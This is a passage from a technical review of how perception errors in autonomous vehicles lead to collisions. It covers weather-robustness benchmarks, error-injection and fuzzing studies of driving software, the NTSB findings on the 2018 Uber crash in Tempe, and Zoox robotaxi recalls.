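Fusing camera and lidar data can give worse results than lidar alone when weather degrades both sensors. On KITTI-C, simulated rain lowered the score of the fused detector Focals Conv from 0.859 to 0.413 and that of the lidar detector SECOND from 0.816 to 0.526. When only the lidar data was noisy, Focals Conv scored higher than SECOND, at 0.821 compared with 0.649.

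Losing a sensor completely can be easier to handle, because the software can check whether data are arriving. *MambaFusion* (2026) trained a fused detector partly on data with one sensor switched off at random. The detector kept 85% of its score without cameras and 67% without lidar. A sensor that sends plausible but wrong data is harder to identify. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) proposes skipping fusion and using only the good sensor's data, while *SARFusion* (2026) selects camera, lidar or fused data separately for each object.

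Both approaches depend on correctly judging which sensor to use. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) estimates each sensor's reliability from the uncertainty in its data. When sensors failed, this method's segmentation score fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for an earlier method. The improvement may not carry over to detecting whole objects.

### Wrong class, wrong place or no detection

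Most of these scores combine several kinds of error. If corrupted data lead a detector to classify a pedestrian as a cyclist, AP counts a missed pedestrian and a false cyclist. If the detector reports nothing, AP counts only the missed pedestrian. Neither Han and colleagues nor Song and colleagues report how often each happened. The stop-sign study has the same limitation, because a model would contribute zero whether it gave the sign another class or found nothing.

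A correctly classified object can also count as missed if its predicted box is in the wrong place. KITTI counts a car as detected only if the predicted and labelled boxes overlap by at least 70%, measured as their shared volume divided by their combined volume. For a car 3.9 metres long, an error of 0.7 metres along its length is enough to fail. A planner would probably still brake for a car reported 0.7 metres too far away, so some of the accuracy lost on KITTI-C may matter little for braking.

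Song and colleagues also ran one test in which the type and severity of corruption changed during each nuScenes drive. The fused detector scored 0.688, but that score does not measure how long each miss lasted.

### Simulated and recorded weather

Dong and colleagues simulated bad weather even though datasets such as Seeing Through Fog and Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions contain real recordings of it. They explain that the recordings come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the usual training data. Any of these differences could lower a detector's score, whereas adding simulated snow to an existing scan leaves everything else the same.

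Dong and colleagues report that detectors' results in simulated weather are consistent with results in recorded bad weather. Their two benchmarks offer some indirect support. Simulated rain reduced the score of the lidar detector PointPillars by 54% on KITTI-C but not at all on nuScenes-C. They suggest that the real rain in nuScenes recordings prepared detectors for simulated rain. If so, real and simulated rain must be similar in ways that matter to a detector. But the datasets also differ in their lidars and scoring rules, which could also explain the result. Training the same detector on nuScenes with and without its rainy drives would be a better test.

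Song and colleagues note that the benchmark's severity levels do not correspond to physical units such as snowfall or visibility, which would be a practical problem even if the simulated weather were realistic. A developer who wants to exclude dense fog from a car's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is designed to drive) cannot convert "fog, level 4" into a visibility in metres. Dong and colleagues also used separate methods for images and lidar scans, so the same level may represent thicker fog for one sensor than for the other.

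The stop-sign study has less realistic weather. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather effects and that its camera images stay sharp at speeds that would blur a real camera's. Han and colleagues list real bad weather among the conditions they did not test. Real faults also occur together, as when a low sun shines through a dirty, wet lens, but most of the benchmark scores come from testing one fault at a time.

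## Simulated driving with errors injected into perception

A detector's score measures how many objects it misses, but not whether the car would have hit any of them. To find out, researchers deliberately add faults to the system and observe what it does, a method called error injection. They usually do this in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what it perceives next. For example, if the simulated car brakes late, the obstacle is closer in the next frame.

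A simulator records exactly where every object is. In an ordinary run, the planner receives a list of these objects, perhaps with some measurement noise. To inject an error, researchers alter the list before it reaches the planner, for example by deleting a car. The planner acts on the altered list, while the simulator checks for collisions using the true positions. Researchers repeat the runs many times with and without injected errors, using the runs without them as a baseline for how many collisions would have happened anyway.

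Altering the list of detected objects takes less work than simulating a faulty camera, and one test can represent several causes. For example, a missing pedestrian could result from a wrong training label, a dirty lens or an attack. But the researchers have to decide how often errors occur, how long they last and which objects they affect, and the collision rate depends heavily on those choices.

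### Six kinds of error at a junction

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. The car starts 250 metres from the junction. On the other street, five vehicles with right of way start about 270 metres away and accelerate from rest to at most 54 km/h. The control software predicts when the junction will be free, chooses the nearest gap the car can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts the throttle and brakes to arrive in the middle of it. A run ends when the car gets across, hits another vehicle or stops for good because it finds no gap.

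The baseline was 8,695 runs with simulated sensor noise but no injected errors. The other 9,661 runs covered 200 combinations of error type, setting, probability and persistence, with about 50 runs each. The table compares the odds of a collision, meaning the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one.

| Injected error | Change to the list of vehicles | Odds relative to baseline | Runs with a collision |
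|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removes one of three crossing vehicles | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| Blind region | Removes vehicles in a strip 40 to 60 degrees wide on the left | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Angular drift | Rotates vehicles' positions by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Phantom | Adds a vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Latency | Delays the list by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 | 2.3% |
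| Linear drift | Multiplies all distances to the junction by one random factor between 0 and 2 | 1.46 | 1.9% |

The paper gives the baseline odds only as 0.01. The standard error implies odds of about 0.013, which corresponds to a collision in 1.3% of baseline runs and 3.9% of runs with injection. The last column of the table comes from the same calculation.

Linear drift was the only error without a statistically significant effect on collisions, but this is weak evidence that it is harmless. The result is based on about nine collisions in nearly 500 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative odds is 0.68 to 2.74.

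Several results depend on the layout of this junction. Rotating the vehicles' positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. The odds were 6.09 times the baseline when the missed or phantom vehicle was first in the line of traffic, but 0.24 times the baseline when it was third, so errors in that position apparently prevented collisions. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the timing and direction of the simulated traffic.

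### Active and inactive errors

The collision rates in the table understate the danger of an error when it is present. Nascimento and colleagues gave each error a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. For a permanent error, the software made one random draw at the start of the run. If the draw did not trigger the error, the run continued without one but still counted as a run with injection. On average, only 18.2% of the runs in the permanent category contained an error.

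Collisions occurred in about 4.8% of all runs in that category. If the runs without an error had the baseline rate of 1.3%, the rate in runs with one must have been about 20%:

(4.8% − 0.818 × 1.3%)/0.182 ≈ 20%.

The software made a new random draw for intermittent errors in every control cycle, about every 14.5 milliseconds. At a probability of 10%, an intermittent error usually lasted one cycle, much less than the 100 milliseconds between frames of a camera recording ten per second. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34 and permanent ones by 3.86, even though four in five of the permanent runs had no error. This fits the earlier finding by Piazzoni and colleagues that the length of detection gaps matters more than the share of frames with a detection.

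The study's other measure, the shortest distance between the car and a crossing vehicle, is harder to trust. The baseline average was 8.62 metres, and the average for permanent errors was 1.73 metres lower. If the 18.2% of runs with an active error caused that whole drop, their average would have to be 9.5 metres below the baseline, which would be a negative distance. The reduction was also almost the same at an error probability of 1% (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres). Something else probably differed between the baseline runs and the runs with injected errors, or the software did not activate errors as the paper describes. The claim that linear drift reduces distances without causing more collisions is doubtful, since its reduction of 1.52 metres is no larger than the reduction at a probability of 1%, when errors were almost always absent.

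The collision figures do not have the same problem. At probabilities of 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline, as one would expect.

### Losing the car ahead

On a motorway, a much shorter error can cause a collision. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car that uses lidar to follow another vehicle. The car had adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, which acted when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the car hit it in 27.3% of motorway runs. The baseline runs in this scenario had no collisions.

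The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, which the tracker estimates by comparing positions over several frames. After the gap, the controller treated the vehicle as a new object and restarted its estimate of the danger. A single new detection gives a distance but not a closing speed. On average, the car began to brake 0.6 seconds later than in the baseline, though Ganiuly and colleagues do not say how much of this delay fell within the gap.

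Suppose the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres per second, and that vehicle keeps a constant speed. Emergency braking should begin at a distance of 12 metres, which is 1.2 seconds before impact. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 8.3 metres to match the other vehicle's speed, so it avoids a collision. If braking begins 0.6 seconds late, only 6 metres remain, and the car hits the other vehicle at a relative speed of about 5 metres per second. In this simple calculation, if braking is always due 1.2 seconds before impact, the delay halves the highest closing speed at which the car can avoid a collision, from 14.4 to 7.2 metres per second.

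Ganiuly and colleagues also tested other errors. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of those cases it lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When detections flickered from frame to frame, the car repeatedly switched between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs. Overestimating distances by 20% delayed braking by half a second on average.

They then changed the controllers but not the perception system. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%, but such a rule also delays braking for a real vehicle that has just reappeared. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced collisions after perception lost a vehicle from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs and increased travel time by 6.8%.

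There are several reasons to treat these percentages with caution. Ganiuly and colleagues do not name their simulator or detector. They report 120 baseline runs per scenario but not how many runs had errors, and 27.3% of 120 is not a whole number. They also give no upper limit for gaps of "more than 0.4 seconds", so the result may include much longer ones. They write in one place that baseline emergency braking never exceeded 6.0 metres per second squared, and in another that it exceeded 6.5 in 4.8% of baseline cases.

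The mechanism is more credible than the exact rate, but it depends on the tracker. By default, Autoware's tracker keeps an object for 1 second without new detections, so it would not normally treat the vehicle as a new object after a gap of 0.4 seconds. It would still have to estimate the vehicle's position during the gap and could miss that the vehicle had started to brake.

Longer gaps do occur. Jha's slides on research into driving-system failures, *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, report a 99th percentile of 31 consecutive missed frames for pedestrian detection and 59.4 for vehicle detection. Even at 30 frames per second, these gaps last about 1 and 2 seconds, respectively.

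### Apollo's own errors

Another approach leaves perception unaltered and looks for scenes in which it fails on its own. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) tested version 7.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Fuzzing means repeatedly and automatically changing a program's input to find inputs that make it fail. The input here was a street scene in the simulator LGSVL. The fuzzing tool, SimsV, added, removed, swapped, moved or turned pedestrians and vehicles, or changed their speed. It kept a changed scene for further changes if Apollo missed more objects in it, or if the scene activated parts of Apollo's neural networks that the previous scene had not.

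The team ran 1,200 rounds: 300 with only a camera, 300 with only lidar and 600 with both. In 300 of the rounds with both sensors, Apollo typically detected cars in about 80% of frames but pedestrians in only about 30%.

Pham and colleagues report that 11 of the 1,200 rounds (0.9%) had adverse outcomes. However, they describe eight collisions, one needless stop and four failures to reach the right destination, which add up to 13, and they do not explain the difference.

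In one collision, Apollo first detected a pedestrian and planned a path that took the person into account. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. Over the four seconds before the crash, it detected the pedestrian in 45% of frames. Detection became reliable only about half a second before impact, too late for the car to stop. The misses came just as Apollo was choosing its path, which an average over those four seconds would not show.

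In another case, Apollo turned left into a deer it never detected. When the team replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, the car did not crash, which is good evidence that perception caused the collision. Other failures had several causes. Apollo sometimes detected a pedestrian late, slowed and then followed the person instead of waiting, which took it into the wrong lane or onto the pavement.

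The 0.9% is not a crash rate for Apollo. Each round lasted five seconds, and the team extended only some of them, to as long as 45 seconds, chosen partly by how close the wrongly perceived objects were to the car's path. Some of the other rounds might also have ended badly if they had continued. But half of the rounds used a single type of sensor, and in 300 others the tool was searching for scenes with missed objects, so the rounds were probably harder than ordinary traffic.

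### Random noise and realistic errors

At Uber's self-driving division, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether injected errors have to copy those of a real detector or whether random noise is good enough (*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*). Their recordings of real drives included both the true positions of road users and raw lidar data, so they could give a planner the output of a real perception system, replace it with simulated output for the same scene, and compare the results over the next three seconds.

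The simulations modelled perception in five ways. The first had no errors. The next two added random noise to objects' positions and deleted objects at random, at the same average rate as the real system missed them. The fourth used a small network to predict errors for each object from its size, position and movement. The fifth used a larger network that also considered the map and what was hidden behind other objects.

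Wong and colleagues report recall, the share of collisions under real output that the simulated output reproduced, and overlap, the number of scenarios with a collision under both outputs divided by the number with a collision under either. With simple random noise, recall was 92.7% and overlap was 34.5%. For every 100 scenarios with a collision under real output, about 269 (92.7/0.345) therefore had one under real or simulated output. About 169 of these were false collisions, which occurred only under simulated output.

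| Simulated perception | Collisions reproduced, out of 100 | Additional false collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 58 | 10 |
| Simple random noise | 93 | 169 |
| Random noise fitted to recorded errors | 94 | 271 |
| Errors predicted for each object | 64 | 10 |
| Errors predicted from the whole scene | 74 | 14 |

With perfect perception, the test missed 42 of every 100 collisions. With random noise it found nearly all of them but predicted 2.6 to 3.7 times as many collisions as the real output produced. The best model predicted 88, although 14 of those were in the wrong scenarios. (The table covers the more advanced of two planners. For the other, the printed overlap without errors is higher than the recall, which is impossible.)

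A likely reason is that real detectors mostly miss objects that are distant or partly hidden, while random deletion is just as likely to remove a car directly ahead. Random shifts in position can also move an obstacle into or out of the car's path. Wong and colleagues also used a version of the perception system without a tracker, so nothing smoothed out errors that changed from frame to frame. A system with a tracker might have coped better with the random noise.

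### Why the collision rates differ

The rates above range from under 1% to more than a quarter, but they are shares of different things.

| Study | Runs counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nascimento and colleagues | All runs with injection on, many with no active error | 3.9% collisions |
| Nascimento and colleagues | Runs with an active permanent error (estimate) | About 20% collisions |
| Ganiuly and colleagues | Highway runs with the vehicle ahead lost for over 0.4 seconds | 27.3% collisions |
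| Pham and colleagues | Short rounds with Apollo's own errors | 0.9% adverse outcomes |

The junction and motorway results are fairly close once the inactive runs are left out. Most of the remaining difference from the Apollo result probably comes from which errors the researchers chose and when those errors occurred. Ganiuly and colleagues removed the one vehicle that the car was following, whereas Apollo's misses included pedestrians and cars that were never going to cross its path.

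Jha gives the clearest example of how much the choice of errors matters. His team also tested Apollo, using 41 types of fault, such as a wrong speed, a vanished obstacle or full throttle. A random sample of faults caused no collisions. The team then built a statistical model of how a fault in one part of Apollo affects its steering, throttle and brakes, and used it to find faults that would leave the car with less free road than it needed to stop. They predicted that 561 faults would cause a collision, and 460 of them, or 82%, did so in simulation. The search took four hours, while trying faults one by one would have taken an estimated two years.

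A developer who injects random faults and sees no crashes has therefore learned little about the rare, dangerous faults. The 561 faults also do not show that Apollo is likely to crash, because the team searched for the worst moments.

### Wrong classes

Most of this evidence concerns objects that are missing, phantom or in the wrong place. Nascimento and colleagues mention class confusion as a possible cause of phantom objects but did not inject wrong classes. Doing so would have made no difference in their setup, because every other road user was a vehicle and the controller received positions without classes. Ganiuly and colleagues did not inject wrong classes either.

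The other two studies may include misclassifications, but their results do not show them separately. SimsV compares pedestrians only with pedestrians and vehicles only with vehicles, so if Apollo classifies a pedestrian as a car, the tool counts a missed pedestrian. The best model from Wong and colleagues can reproduce a misclassification, but they do not report how many collisions involved one.

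Only Jha lists wrong classes as separate faults. Nine of his 41 fault types set an object's class to vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the camera, lidar or combined output, and three others make the object disappear. He does not report how many of the 561 dangerous faults belonged to each type. He argues that attacks that only change what a detector reports, such as those on stop signs, are unlikely to cause a hazard, because tracking and other sensors can compensate.

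The tests with missing objects give a rough idea of the risk from misclassification, which they didn't test directly. Depending on the planner, a wrong class can have the same effect as a missed detection or no effect, as Autoware's settings show. It can also make the software lose an object's history, as Uber's software did before the Tempe crash. Even if the detector reported an object in every frame, braking could then start late, as it did in the tests by Ganiuly and colleagues.

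### From the simulator to the road

Error injection estimates the chance of a collision given a certain error in a certain situation. Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how often the error and the situation occur together on real roads, which failure-rate models are meant to estimate. A simulator cannot supply that frequency, because the researchers set how often the two occur together in the simulation. Nascimento and colleagues therefore limit their collision figures to the one junction and the simplified controller they tested.

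Simulated sensors are another weakness when researchers test the whole system. LGSVL could not simulate radar for Apollo, so Pham and colleagues tested Apollo without a sensor it was designed to use. They also warn that surface materials, lighting and weather affect real lidar in ways that simulators may not reproduce. A pedestrian that Apollo misses in simulation might be easier or harder to detect in reality. Injecting errors directly into the list of objects avoids this problem, but then the test cannot show whether a real detector would ever make those errors.

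Ganiuly and colleagues argue that the failures they found come from the design of common controllers, not from the simulator. That is reasonable for the basic mechanism, since any controller that discards an object's history needs time to rebuild it. But the 27.3% crash rate in such cases may not hold for production cars, whose trackers, other sensors and braking rules may differ.

Simulated road users may also behave unlike real ones. In the tests by Wong and colleagues, the simulated road users followed paths fixed in advance. A real driver might brake or swerve when a self-driving car pulled out, which would prevent some of the simulated collisions. But a real driver following too closely might hit a car that had braked for an object that wasn't there, and the motorway study counted no such crashes.

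## Crash investigations and recalls

Unlike researchers who inject errors and see whether a crash follows, crash investigators work back from a crash to the faults. They often find several and have to judge which ones affected the outcome.

Two US agencies produced most of the records used here. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but doesn't regulate cars or assign legal blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and receives the reports manufacturers must file when they recall a product. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means updating the software on its own fleet.

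### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running experimental software from Uber's self-driving division, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the main public account, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software separately.

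The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her continuously from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
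| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

These changes fit the definition of random misclassification, since the software gave her several wrong classes and nobody intended any of them. She was pushing a bicycle, so the class "bicycle" was at least partly right, but it still led to the wrong prediction because the software predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

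### Why the changing class mattered

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from what objects of its class usually do. Whenever the class changed, the software kept the object's current position but stopped using the earlier ones, which would have shown that the woman was walking across the road. The software had no usual behaviour for an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

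Autoware's default tracker sorts classes into groups, and each of these changes would have moved her from one group to another, so it could have lost her tracking history too.

The changes in classification do not fully explain the software's wrong predictions. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it continuously classified the woman as a bicycle. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 1.5 metres sideways in that time. The software again had a short history of her positions, yet it kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to how a bicycle was expected to move than to her recorded movement.

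At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the pedestrian as "other" again and treated her as standing still, partly in the car's lane. It planned to steer around her to the right, but she was walking in that direction, so the plan would have taken the car across her path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her.

Even if the software had classified the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted her path, because by default it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it continuously detected the person as a pedestrian. If it had classified her correctly in half the frames, it would still have kept discarding her movement history.

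In one passage, NTSB writes that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. This conflates the failure to classify her, which was a perception fault, with a fault in predicting her path. Elsewhere in the same report, NTSB explains that the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of jaywalking. NTSB's analysis lists the two faults separately, along with the loss of tracking history.

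### What braking could have achieved

The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The recorded speeds put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it needed a constant deceleration of

v²/(2d) = 19.3²/(2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared.

Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9.0 metres per second squared on that road, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. It had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car would take 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, longer than the time left.

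If avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real or find another path. It also gave the operator time to take over, although the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

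After that second, the software would brake to its permitted maximum only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from the woman. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

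The effect of immediate braking can be estimated from the recorded speeds. With Uber's limits, a car with initial speed v would have slowed to v − 2.5t² after t seconds and travelled vt − (5/6)t³. It would have covered the 22.3 metres in about 1.23 seconds and slowed by only 3.8 metres per second. The table compares this result with those under other assumptions.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
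|---|---|
| Actual crash | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits: up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 1.6 metres short |

The limit on how quickly braking could build up made more difference than the limit on maximum braking. Removing the one-second suppression but keeping both limits would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. Without the build-up limit, the same maximum braking would have reduced the energy of the impact by about four-fifths.

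These figures are approximate. They assume the car was not already slowing, but it had begun to slow gently for a right turn. With that slowing included, the impact speed under Uber's limits would have been about 30 mph. The last two rows also assume the brakes act instantly, but real brakes take time to respond. A delay of a tenth of a second would use up the 1.6-metre margin in the last row.

Recognising the hazard earlier would have helped more than harder braking. With one more second of warning, the car could have started to brake about 2.2 seconds before impact and, by the same calculation, stopped within Uber's own limits, without an emergency or any suppression of braking. At that point the software had been detecting the woman for more than three seconds, but it predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

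### The disabled Volvo braking system

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both systems switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered them incompatible with Uber's system because the radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize between commands from the two companies' systems.

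Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded. It varied the woman's walking speed and angle to create 20 versions of the crash. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo assumed in its simulation that the car's sensors worked perfectly, so the results could not show whether they would have detected a woman with a bicycle at night. The results also do not fit well with the system's stated limits. According to the NTSB, pedestrian braking worked at speeds up to 43 mph and could slow the car by up to 28 mph. In the simulation, the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph when braking began and slowed to under 10 mph, a reduction of more than 33 mph.

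A physical test better supports the claim. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

### The operator

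The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again with about 1 second left.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site, or no later than about 2 seconds before impact. In principle, the driver had somewhat longer, because the calculation appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. A car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in that time.

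NTSB also found that Uber's weak safety procedures contributed to the crash. About five months before it, Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. NTSB warned that people are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, so relying on one operator to correct the software's mistakes was risky. Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected, also contributed.

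Pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks were a foreseeable problem. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber used dummies to train operators for these encounters. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Each trip tested the software together with its operator, so trips without a crash are weak evidence about how the software would have performed alone.

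### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had made several changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed.
- It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked even if that could only reduce the force of a collision.
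- The limit on how quickly braking could build up rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on, after Uber changed its radar frequency.
- Each car carried two operators, and a camera system warned the driver after several seconds of looking away.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

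The simulation does not show which change mattered most. The new software included improvements beyond those listed and classified her correctly, so the simulation barely tested the benefit of keeping her history. Running the old classifier with the new prediction software would have tested that benefit directly. Uber also ran the simulation itself, after it knew what the software had to recognise.

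Uber said the car did not brake hard for false alarms more often after the changes, but the tests were on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. With the new build-up limit and the same maximum braking, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 30 metres from 43 mph. At the lower speed it can wait longer before braking, so Uber's results do not show how often false alarms would have occurred at the speed of the Tempe crash.

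### Tempe and label noise

The NTSB's findings on the Tempe crash mention that the software could not classify the woman, but they do not trace this to wrong labels in the training data. Investigators also did not find a broken sensor. Uber had calibrated the sensors five days before the crash, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

The class may have kept changing because the training data included too few people pushing bicycles at night, or because annotators labelled them inconsistently, since a person and a bicycle together can reasonably fit more than one class. Darkness may also have contributed by leaving the software with little useful camera data for most of the approach, even though all its sensors worked. The woman becomes visible in the recording from the system's forward camera only about 2 seconds before impact, and NTSB's timeline attributes every class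 to radar or lidar.

The crash shows that a detector can find a pedestrian in good time and the car can still fail to brake. A test that checked only whether the system had detected an object at the pedestrian's position would have recorded a success from 5.6 seconds before impact. Misclassifying her became dangerous because the prediction software discarded her history, and late recognition became more dangerous because the planner then waited. Correct classification might have prevented the crash, but so might changes to either the prediction software or the planner.

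### Smoke at a fire scene

A more recent case involved a detection failure. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its cars and described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which it first submitted on 8 July.

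Firefighters had not blocked the area with cones when the car arrived. It entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote Zoox employee, and the firefighters placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries. It released a software update on 15 July and revised its report the next day.

Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This wording covers both perception and planning, as does the remedy, an update that improves the software's existing ability to detect and respond to smoke. Zoox left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank in both the first report and the NHTSA version of 16 July.

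At least three faults fit the description. Smoke may have kept the cameras and lidar from detecting the vehicles and people behind it, much as simulated fog lowers detectors' scores. The sensors may have recorded the smoke clearly while the software failed to recognise it as a reason to slow down. Or the software may have recognised the smoke too late. The hard braking suggests that the car eventually detected something in its way, either the smoke or an object inside it.

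The remedy depends on which problem occurred. If the sensors cannot penetrate the smoke, more training will not reveal what is behind it, and the car has to slow down. If the software misinterpreted good data, training it on correctly labeled examples of smoke might solve the problem. Zoox also took steps to keep its cars away from active fires, which would help in either case.

Zoox reports that this was the only event of its kind, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often its cars had encountered heavy smoke. One failure in a hundred encounters would suggest a rare fault, but if this was the first encounter, the observed failure rate would be 100%.

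The incident was also part of a wider problem. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) notes that, a week earlier, the head of NHTSA had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Missed detections may not explain the whole pattern, since a car can also get in the way for other reasons, such as a planner failing to find a route.

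### Earlier Zoox recalls

Other Zoox recalls show how difficult it can be to infer a perception fault from what a car did. On 1 May 2025, the company filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (NHTSA, 2025) for 270 units of its software. Shepardson (2025) reported that the problem arose above 40 mph, when another vehicle edged out of a driveway at right angles to the road. The robotaxi may have detected that vehicle correctly but wrongly predicted what it would do next, in which case a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

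A week later, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began moving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). The perception system could have lost track of the rider, because people on the ground look unlike most pedestrians in training data and, when close to the car, may be in a sensor's blind spot. But the system could also have detected the rider correctly, and the planner could have moved the car because it calculated that the path ahead was clear.

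In August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made too wide a right turn and crossed partly into the opposing lane, which was more clearly a fault of driving than of perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) records the event in a recall of software from before 19 December. A perception error can cause a wide turn, for example if the car avoids an object that isn't there, but a car can also turn too widely when it has classified every object correctly.

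Cars that brake too readily also cause crashes. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Zoox after two of its vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists were injured running into them from behind. Shepardson reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2025, after Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to update their software. False detections or an overcautious planner could cause such braking.

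These injuries show that Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, even though its solution was dangerous. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures do not show how many of those 25 cars had braked needlessly, since drivers also run into cars that stop for good reason.

### Waymo and school buses

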